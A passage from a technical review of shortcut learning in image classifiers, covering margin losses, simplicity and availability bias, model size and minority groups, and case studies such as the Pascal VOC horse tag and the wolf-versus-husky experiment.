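| Damped margin | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% |
| Mirrored loss | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| Squared penalty | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |

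All four losses did better than cross-entropy in every column. But each figure is an average over only two runs, and the two CelebA runs behind the 72.8% had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the results are weak evidence for ranking the four losses against each other.

The worst-group accuracies for cross-entropy are also well above the 41.1% and 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary training on CelebA and Waterbirds. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think large values of both keep the margins from growing, and so act like margin control. Their loss curves are consistent with this but come from only two settings. In the linear task, however, stronger weight decay made the results worse, because using the large shortcut requires smaller weights than using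 the core feature.

### Variation within groups

Lim and colleagues dispute that the pursuit of large margins is the main cause. They studied a linear network trained with squared error on unlimited data. The images form clusters, such as waterbirds on water, and are scattered around the centre of each one. In the simplest case the centres lie at right angles to one another, and the trained network's weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

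πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the images, m the distance of its centre from zero, and V the average variance within clusters.

Suppose two clusters both have m = 1, and one contains 95% of the images and the other 5%. If there is no variation within clusters, both weights are 1, so cluster size makes no difference. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. If V is 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05, so the large cluster's direction has about ten times the weight. A weight on any direction adds error from the random scatter of every image in the dataset, but it helps classify only the images in its own cluster. As the weight on a rare cluster's direction grows, the added error soon outweighs the benefit.

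Squared error has a finite best solution and does not drive margins towards infinity, so margin maximisation does not cause this imbalance. Lim and colleagues then added the squared penalty. With squared error, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged. With cross-entropy, the ratios between the weights approach those of the squared-error solution as the penalty grows. Margin control can therefore still produce a classifier that favours the large clusters.

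The two analyses reach opposite conclusions because they describe different data, so both can be true. In the model of Puli and colleagues, the core feature is exactly +1 or −1, with no scatter. Minimizing squared error on those data would also select the core feature alone, since that gives zero error, and so would applying a very strong penalty. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, every direction is noisy, so no linear classifier can give all images the same margin, and the theorem about equal margins doesn't apply.

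They do disagree about photographs. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, with cross-entropy, squared error and the squared penalty. For Waterbirds they defined a "shortcut label" that counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is also on water. Under all three losses, the network's answers matched this label on about 83% of test images and the true label on about 82%. For CelebA the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. This is weak evidence that the shortcut dominates, because the gaps are small and the researchers chose the shortcut labels after looking at the network's predictions. Still, the penalty seems to have left much of the problem in place. Some of the difference between the two papers' results may arise because Lim and colleagues used a single penalty strength, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned theirs. Even in the tuned results, worst-group accuracy never rose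 above 83%, so uneven margins are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Larger models and minority groups

If networks fail by memorising exceptions, a network with more capacity to memorise might do worse on them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). An overparameterised network has more than enough weights to fit every training image. They used a reweighted loss, which divides each image's loss by its group's share of the data so that all four groups count equally.

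On CelebA, a small ResNet was trained at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest version could not fit all its training images and had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4% on test images. In versions wide enough to fit every training image, worst-group accuracy fell below 40%, even as average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier was trained on random features computed from the output of a fixed network. With 90 features, its worst-group accuracy was 73.4%. With enough features to fit every training image, it was at most 57.6%.

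The result depends on reweighting, though it is often quoted without it. Under the ordinary loss, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Reweighting helped the small models, which could not memorise the minority images and had to learn a pattern that fitted them. It stopped helping once the models could memorise those images. Late in training, multiplying an example's loss by 20 has nearly the same effect as lowering its margin by ln 20, or about 3, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. In a linear model, the max-margin solution is the same with or without the weights.

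Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the minority only if the majority was large enough and the shortcut was less noisy than the core feature. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better. Larger models also did better on the photographs when the researchers discarded majority images until all groups were equal in size. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%.

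They also proved a version of this for a linear model. The core feature in that model is noisy, so the shortcut adds information about the label even when the core feature is known. The theorem therefore fits Waterbirds poorly, because the bird determines the label there, and Puli and colleagues criticise it on this ground. Puli and colleagues also prove a corollary showing that a model can prefer the shortcut without being overparameterised.

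Later work supports the claim about memorisation more clearly than the claim about model size. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a much larger gap between training and test accuracy in minority groups than in majority groups. It also traced the memorisation to particular parts of the network, which greatly affected minority accuracy but had very little effect on majority accuracy. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that minority error peaks at certain model sizes, rather than changing steadily with size. These sizes depend on the number of features relative to the number of examples. The theory also predicts that a gap between groups can remain however large the model becomes.

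The main evidence that larger size is not generally harmful comes from pretrained networks. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned networks of several sizes until they had almost no training loss. Larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a class-balancing method that suited the dataset. An earlier study they cite also found no harm from size in pretrained networks, but it did not examine class balance.

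The method of balancing the classes mattered because of memorisation. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues drew blond and non-blond people equally often, so the network saw the same few blond men repeatedly. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, which they attribute to overfitting on those men. Removing non-blond people instead kept every blond man in the training set without the repetition, and worst-group accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes by removing landbirds lowered worst-group accuracy, because many of the 184 landbirds on water were lost.

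## What makes a cue easy to learn

Puli and colleagues' linear model learned its shortcut first because that input was ten times larger than the core feature. This does not explain what makes a cue easy to learn in an image. To study that, researchers have built datasets in which they separately control how easy a cue is to extract and how reliable it is.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) defined availability as the factors that make a network use a cue more than its predictivity would justify. On its own, this definition is nearly circular, since a cue counts as available because networks use it. Hermann and colleagues therefore proposed two sources of availability that they could set before training.

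Each artificial example is generated from a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, zₛ for the shortcut and z꜀ for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ when y is +1 and on −μ when y is −1. A number's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

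The network sees neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

x = αₛ · wₛ · zₛ + α꜀ · w꜀ · z꜀

where wₛ and w꜀ are fixed random directions of length 1. The factor α is the amplification, which is the first source of availability. It can stand for a cue that is strong or for one that many pixels repeat. The other source is nesting. To nest a cue, the researchers pass its part of the input through several layers of a random network, which keeps the information but makes it harder to recover.

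After training, they tested each network on 900 combinations of zₛ and z꜀, including many in which the two conflict, and calculated

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(zₛ)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z꜀)| )

where n is the number of combinations and ŷ is the network's answer, written as 1 or 0. Reliance is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is then

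bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

The best classifier for such data is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical method. Even LDA makes some use of the shortcut, so a network's bias is its reliance minus LDA's. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, and the correlation between zₛ and z꜀ that Hermann and colleagues used, LDA gives zₛ about 40% of the weight of z꜀ and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that followed both cues equally would have a reliance of zero and therefore a bias of about 0.67.

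When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, a fully connected network with eight layers preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it preferred the shortcut even when the core feature was more predictive. In a test with a shortcut 64 times as large as the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85, the bias toward the shortcut grew with the number of layers. The bias was also larger in networks with non-linear units than in networks without them, both for ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, and for tanh, an S-shaped curve. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

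### Do linear models have the bias?

Linear networks were relatively unbiased in these experiments, and Hermann and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer linear network has no availability bias. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model can still rely on a shortcut more than on a perfect core feature. The two results are compatible because they concern different measures and different data.

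Hermann and colleagues' proof uses the neural tangent kernel. It rescales one cue in the input, compares the network's function before and after, and asks which cue's rescaling changes the function more. The comparison ignores any constant factor. In a ReLU network the more amplified cue, here the shortcut, has the greater effect if

αₛ · μₛ > α꜀ · μ꜀

By this rule, a classifier relies more on a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than on a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut is 1.24 times as large. At a predictivity of 0.6, the shortcut would have to be about five times as large. The rule predicts only the direction of the bias. The two cues' effects first differ in the ninth derivative, and the calculation replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

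In a linear network, rescaling either cue leaves the function unchanged apart from a constant factor, so the measured bias is zero. But the function itself is proportional to

αₛ² · μₛ · zₛ + α꜀² · μ꜀ · z꜀

If the cues are equally predictive and the shortcut is ten times as large, zₛ gets 100 times the weight of z꜀. Size has the same squared effect in the first training steps of Puli and colleagues' model. So a network can have no availability bias, as the theorem defines it, and still follow the larger cue almost every time the two conflict.

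The theorem also assumes that the variation within each class is very small. Lim and colleagues criticise this assumption because, in their analysis, that variation makes a linear network favour some directions over others. The assumption also fits poorly with the idea of an unreliable shortcut, since both cues are right almost every time if the variation is tiny compared with the distance between the classes.

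The linear networks in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, which used full-sized variation, had little bias for a different reason. Each input contains 100 values but varies in only two directions, so a linear model has no spare inputs it can use to memorise exceptions. The researchers also trained with squared error, and the linear model with the lowest squared error is LDA, whatever the amplification. A linear network that trains for long enough therefore becomes LDA, the classifier that defines zero bias.

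| | Hermann and colleagues, theorem | Hermann and colleagues, experiments | Puli and colleagues, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Effect of rescaling a cue | Reliance compared with the best classifier | Accuracy when the shortcut is usually wrong |
| Loss | Squared error | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Training examples | Unlimited | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Noise inputs | None | None | 298 |
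| Variation in the cues within a class | Close to zero | Standard deviation of 1 | None in the core feature; the shortcut is sometimes reversed |

A linear model therefore avoids relying on the spurious cue when it has plenty of data, no noise to memorise and enough training under a loss with a finite best solution. Non-linear networks were biased towards the cue even on data where a linear model did well, which is good evidence that non-linearity adds to the bias. Part of the extra bias could still come from memorisation, because a non-linear network can fit exceptions that a linear model with two useful directions cannot.

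### Size on the page

One simple way to amplify a cue in an image is to make it cover more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in random positions on a 224 by 224 image. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut, and the square's colour encoded the core feature. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which the circle covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square.

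The network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size when the colours were equally predictive. When the circle was four times as large, the network favoured it even if its colour was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this is why classifiers rely more on backgrounds and textures, which often cover much of a photograph, than on smaller objects.

They then tested the idea on Waterbirds by training ResNet-18 networks on 1,200 images. The bird matched the label in 99% of the images, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best classifier. The same happened when the networks had to label CelebA portraits as attractive or not, with smiling as the other cue. Predictivity alone therefore couldn't explain how much the networks used either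 cue.

In a further set of experiments, the researchers changed the background's availability in several ways:

- they enlarged the bird, which left less room for the background;
- they divided the image into nine squares, with the bird in the middle, and blanked out some of the others;
- they turned the background grey;
- they blurred the background or covered it with noise.

Each change made the networks rely more on the bird, and accuracy on birds against the wrong background rose. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained, was also sensitive to such changes.

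These tests separate availability from predictivity less cleanly than the experiments with circles and squares do. A larger bird is easier to recognise. Blanking out part of a lake also removes evidence that it is a lake, and a fully blanked-out background predicts nothing. The tests show that size and colour matter in photographs, but some of the improvement may come from removing information rather than making the remaining information harder to extract.

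### When every cue is perfect

Another way to study availability is to make all cues equally predictive and see which one a network learns to rely on. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called WCST-ML. The method is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and switch when the rule changes.

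In a WCST-ML training set, the cues always change together. For example, every image in one class might show a small red square and every image in another a large blue ellipse. The test set contains all combinations, such as a large red square, and the researchers score the network's answers once for each cue, using that cue to define the right answer. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for any other cue.

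The researchers applied the method to dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background, and added colour. The cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation. They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, ten times each. All three relied almost entirely on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer did no better than guessing on every other cue, while ResNet-20 made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the set of matching cues, scale became dominant.

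They repeated the test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but these preferences were much weaker than in the test on shapes. The three cues together could not explain the networks' perfect scores on faces in which all the cues agreed, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue. The order of preference on faces is therefore less informative than the order on shapes.

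### Basins, flatness and description length

Scimeca and colleagues proposed that training favours a cue when more settings of the weights produce a classifier that uses it. If far more settings produce a classifier that uses colour than one that uses orientation, training is more likely to end at one that uses colour. They looked for signs of this in ResNet-20.

To estimate the size of each basin of attraction, they first trained a network to use one cue by labelling images with every combination of cues according to that cue alone. They then moved its weights some distance in a random direction and retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed. Networks first trained on colour went back to using colour even when their weights had been moved far, while networks trained on other cues switched to colour once their weights had been moved far enough. This test measures how far the weights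 can move before the network changes cues, which is only a rough guide to a basin's volume in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

The researchers also connected pairs of networks by paths of weight settings along which the training loss stayed close to zero. Most networks along the path between a colour network and an orientation network used colour. This again suggests that colour solutions are more common, although each path covers only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings.

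The second observation concerns flatness, or how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. On dSprites, the loss rose more slowly around networks that relied on colour than around those that relied on orientation. On UTKFace, however, it rose more steeply for gender than for age, even though networks preferred gender. Flatness therefore doesn't explain in general which cues networks prefer.

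Their proposed underlying cause is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Earlier theory gives a bound on the probability that random weights produce a function f,

p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Complicated rules should therefore occupy little of the weight space. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues used the number of weights that a version of ResNet-20 needed to fit the labels with less than 1% error.

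| Cue in dSprites | Order of preference in ResNet-20 | Order of basin size | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | More than 273,000 |

Ranking the cues by number of weights matches the order of preference exactly, and ranking them by basin size nearly does. But this comparison covers only four cues in one artificial dataset. The estimate also comes from training networks of the same design by gradient descent, so it partly measures the ease of learning it is meant to explain. Scimeca and colleagues did not make this estimate for the faces, or count how often random weights produce each kind of classifier.

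### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend toward simple solutions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Wilson credits it for their good performance on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it also causes shortcuts. By their definition, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

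The simplest feature in the artificial data is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. In a more complex "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the number line. With five slabs, the order is A, B, A, B, A, so separating the classes takes four cuts.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with 50 inputs, each of which was enough to determine the label. One input was simple. In the other 49, the classes alternated across five ranges of values, called slabs. The researchers then shuffled one kind of input between test examples, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple input lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab inputs did not change their answers. The networks were able to learn the slab inputs, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple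 one.

They also proved a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network with one simple input, one three-slab input and many noise inputs. The weights on the simple input grow to roughly √d times those on the slab input, where d is the number of inputs. Like the complex feature in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR data, the slab input has no average correlation with the label. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1, and follows training until the examples have almost reached that margin. Once they reach it, the simple input leaves no error for the slab input to correct.

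The bias remained when the simple input was less reliable. In another experiment, that input could predict the right answer only 95% of the time, while each of 49 seven-slab inputs was always right. Six networks of different sizes, each trained with the best of 180 combinations of settings, scored between 94% and 95% on test data, and shuffling the seven-slab inputs had no effect, as before. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data.

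In an image experiment, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing 0 with cars in one class and 1 with trucks in the other. They trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images. Replacing the digits at random reduced all four networks to about chance accuracy, while replacing the photographs had no effect. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result. The photographs were slightly less useful than the digits, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to distinguish cars from trucks without a digit. But a network that used the photographs at all would still have scored well above 50% when the digits were random.

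Shah and colleagues also tried to weaken the preference in the slab data by changing the training. They tested three optimisers, four activation functions (the non-linear functions inside each unit), different starting weights, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. None of these made a difference. Starting from a network that already used the slabs helped somewhat, but after further training even this network relied partly on the simple input.

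### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks, which helps if the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data in which all the inputs had five slabs. Networks with different starting weights relied on different inputs, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. The researchers then combined a simple input that predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time with seven-slab inputs that predicted it perfectly. Every network relied on the simple input and made the same mistakes, so the ensembles' accuracy stayed at 75%.

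This suggests that ensembles are a limited remedy for shortcuts in photographs. They can combine several easy cues, such as colour and texture, but they won't add a difficult one that none of their members has learned.

The networks still ignored the photographs after adversarial training. This method had seemed more promising because a network that uses both the digit and the photograph should be harder to fool. Shah and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to at least 98% because the networks learned to read the digits more robustly.

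*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) reports success with a different attack, which could change the digit in any way but could not alter the photograph. Three networks trained against this attack scored between 88.6% and 91.2% when the digits were random, compared with about 49% after ordinary training. Their accuracy on images with the correct digit fell from almost 100% to around 90%, which is roughly the accuracy possible from the photographs alone.

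Choosing the attack required knowing that the digit was the shortcut and where it was, which the labels did not contain. Someone with that knowledge could also have covered the digit up. The experiment shows that the networks could learn the photographs once the digit was unreliable, but it doesn't provide a way to find an unknown shortcut.

### Activation functions and architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that much of the simplicity bias that many researchers have attributed to gradient descent is present before training. They filled networks with random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways, including how quickly the output fluctuates as the input changes. ReLU networks nearly always produced simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights.

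With tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Network width did not affect complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the functions simple at any depth. Most modern image networks contain several of these components.

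These results make it harder to equate simplicity with availability. Greater depth did not make random ReLU networks simpler, yet it increased the shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' trained ReLU networks. Tanh networks also had a shortcut bias, although random tanh networks can be much more complex. Something in training, or in how a network represents a particular cue, must therefore also matter.

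In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different activation function could change which cue a network uses. They represented the function as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. They trained a network with the function held fixed, adjusted the points to improve accuracy on validation images, and then repeated both steps with new random weights.

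The training images were collages of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which indicated the label. A fully connected ReLU network used only the digit, and it scored about 10%, no better than guessing, when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then developed two activation functions, one using validation images in which only the photograph was informative and the other using images in which only the digit was. Each function made the network rely more on the part of the collage that was informative in its validation images.

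The shift was incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained without a competing digit, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. The method also requires validation images in which the shortcut no longer works. Shah and colleagues tried four common activation functions and could not change the preference, which is compatible with this result because none of those functions had been designed for the complex feature.

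A weaker preference for simple functions would not necessarily improve image classifiers in general. When Teney and colleagues developed activation functions for ordinary classification on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets, they gained very little over ReLU. When they started from ReLU, the result was close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU already in wide use. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes between image tasks rather than treating the bias as helpful for all of them. It also proposes a frequency-based measure of the bias, because earlier measures depended on carefully controlled datasets such as the collages.

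## Cues found in collections of photographs

In an ordinary photograph collection, researchers may learn of a shortcut only when a classifier fails or when somebody examines how it reaches its answers. In three famous stories, a horse detector relied on a source tag in the corner of the picture, a wolf detector relied on snow, and a tank detector relied on the weather. People often say that all three involved a neural network in ordinary training, but this is inaccurate for the first two and undocumented for the third.

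### The horse detector

The horse photographs come from Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures came from one horse-themed website and have a small copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) reported a classifier that relied on this tag. The better-known account is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

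Both papers compare two classifiers. The one that used the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design rather than a deep network. It converts the photograph to greyscale, describes the edges in many small overlapping patches, and compares these descriptions with a vocabulary of 256 typical ones. It does this for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quarters, then joins the results into one list of numbers. A linear max-margin model uses this list to separate horses from everything else. Only this last step uses the labels, so the training doesn't back-propagate through layers.

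The other classifier was a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Pascal VOC. Average precision for horses is 100% when a classifier ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one. The two classifiers had nearly the same average precision, 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the network, so their benchmark scores did not reveal that they worked differently.

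Lapuschkin and colleagues found the difference with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score among the pixels. It starts with the score for "horse" and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit shares out the relevance it receives in proportion to what its inputs contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the sum inside unit j, zᵢⱼ is the part of that sum that came from input i, and R is relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to its sum, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 1. The full rule adds a small constant to avoid dividing by a number near zero. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score, and plotting them gives a heatmap. Back-propagation down to the pixels instead measures how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

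The Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest over the tag, while the network's were brightest over the horse and rider. A heatmap only divides up a score, so the researchers' edits to the pictures provide more convincing evidence. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher-vector classifier from recognising the horse, but barely changed the network's output. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it "horse".

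Deep networks can still learn to rely on such tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The Fisher-vector classifier has separate inputs for each part of the picture, so a mark that is always in the same place has its own inputs. The network had also been trained on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, before it was trained on Pascal VOC. Malhotra and colleagues' networks relied on a planted pixel despite pretraining, but that pixel marked every image in a class. In Pascal VOC, four out of five horse pictures had no tag, so a network that ignored the horses themselves would have had a high loss.

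### How much context each classifier used

In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes drawn around each object in Pascal VOC to measure how much classifiers relied on context. They divided the average relevance of pixels outside the box by the average relevance of pixels inside it, counting only pixels that contributed evidence for the class. A ratio of 1 means that background pixels mattered as much as object pixels on average.

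| Class | Fisher-vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The Fisher-vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and parts of a boat that hid the water lowered its score for "boat". It classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". The network relied on the boat's outline, and parts of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat".

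The 2016 paper's conclusion that deep networks ignore context fits aeroplanes well, but not every class. Across all 20 classes, the average ratio was 0.30 for the network and 0.43 for the Fisher-vector classifier, but the network's ratio was higher in eight classes. Most of the classes where the network used a lot of context were indoor objects. Chairs, sofas and dining tables often appear in the same picture, so a table is real evidence for a chair. The ratio is only approximate because an object's box can include background, such as the sky around a slanting aeroplane.

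### A band of repeated pixels

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work in 2019. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), shrinks the heatmaps for one class to 20 by 20 values, links each heatmap to the ones most like it, and finds groups with few links between them. It found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horses. The classifier used a horse and rider as evidence in one group, the hurdles of a showjumping course in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

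SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. The network required square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain blue sky at their edges, so the padding produced smooth bands along the top and bottom, which the network had learned to use as evidence for an aeroplane.

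To check this, they filled the band in other ways, and each lowered the average aeroplane score on pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, a plain random colour less, and sky blue least. On pictures of other things, a plain band in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score.

Of the shortcuts in these two papers, only this one supports the usual claim that gradient training leads classifiers to rely on spurious cues, because SGD had fitted this network to the labels. The shortcut was modest, since most of the evidence still came from the aeroplanes themselves. The researchers had also added the cue while preparing the data, so it was not in the original photographs.

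Both classifiers found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles. The deep network's heatmaps, however, were bright over the horse and the rider's knees and dark over the hurdle, which suggests that it was not using the hurdle. It may have been responding to the horse's shape, because a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump is tall and narrow in the frame. Pictures that contain a suspected cue often differ from the rest in other ways, so editing the picture is a safer test than sorting pictures by the cue.

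### Huskies, wolves and tanks

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. To test whether explanations help people notice a flaw, the paper deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. The training set was 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is a linear model, fitted to the output of the first pooling layer of a pretrained network.

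On 60 other pictures, the model answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It had been trained on only 20 examples, and snow matched the label in all of them, so using the animal would not have fit the labels any better. Taking the features from an early layer probably also favoured snow, because early layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, which a linear model can't easily combine to recognise a muzzle.

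The experiment tested 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, including two mistakes, one on a picture of a wolf without snow and the other on a picture of a husky in snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of each picture had led to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Some of that change may have come from being asked the same questions twice, since the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the explanations.

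Later accounts have tended to omit that the researchers arranged the wolf and husky example. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, list it simply as another case of a model learning an artefact. The original paper also reports a shortcut that nobody arranged, but in text rather than photographs. A classifier of online discussion posts scored 94.0% on the usual test and 57.3% on a separate collection about religion. A version trained without many of the words that don't generalise scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone choosing by the usual test would have picked the classifier that did worse on the separate collection.

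There is much less evidence for the story of the tank detector. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network seems to work perfectly, but then somebody notices that the photographers took the tank pictures in one kind of weather and the pictures of empty forest in another. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in print in 1992 without identifying the project. Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions for the online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found that they differ on the decade, the country and even the cue, and found no dataset or technical report to support any of them. Such a failure is entirely plausible, since networks can learn to rely on planted cues, but the story is not evidence that it happened.

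### Backgrounds in gradient-trained networks

Better evidence about backgrounds comes from networks that researchers trained in the ordinary way and then tested on changed pictures. For example, the camera-trap classifier of Beery and colleagues made more errors at new locations. However, a new location changes the scenery and may also change how far the animals stand from the camera or which way the camera points.

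In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, then tested networks on the backgrounds alone and on the objects placed against other backgrounds. The networks classified backgrounds with no object in them much more accurately than chance. By searching for the most misleading background for each object, the researchers could make a network misclassify up to 88% of the objects it could otherwise recognise. This is a worst-case figure, because the search tries many backgrounds for each object and needs only one to cause an error, and a randomly chosen background causes far fewer errors.

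They also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. *Analyzing Classifiers* had reported similar evidence from heatmaps of three networks trained on ImageNet, in which GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate, assigned the least relevance to context. Lapuschkin and colleagues were cautious about explaining this result because the networks differed in their types of layer as well as in depth.

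Backgrounds are easy to learn partly because they cover so many pixels, as Hermann and colleagues argued. The number of photographs in a class also matters. A class with thousands of photographs will usually include some taken in unusual places, but if a collection has only ten photographs of speedboats, all ten may show open water, in which case the agreement rate is 1 by accident.

In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network on the full collection, where all classes are the same size, and another on a version where the classes range from common to rare. Then they computed class activation maps, a simpler kind of heatmap, for the same pictures in both networks and measured how similar the maps were.

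The maps were very similar for the common classes but much less similar for the rare ones. Wan and colleagues interpret this drop as attention drifting from the object to its surroundings, and give the example of a speedboat for which the map highlights the ocean. However, a low similarity shows only that the map has changed, and a network trained on very few speedboats could produce a poor map without using the water. Another result does support their interpretation. When they took a picture from a rare class and computed the map for the common class that the network ranked most likely, that map was closer to the reference than the map for the correct class. So the network could still locate something like the right region, but did not connect it with the rare label.

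### The watermark on the cartons

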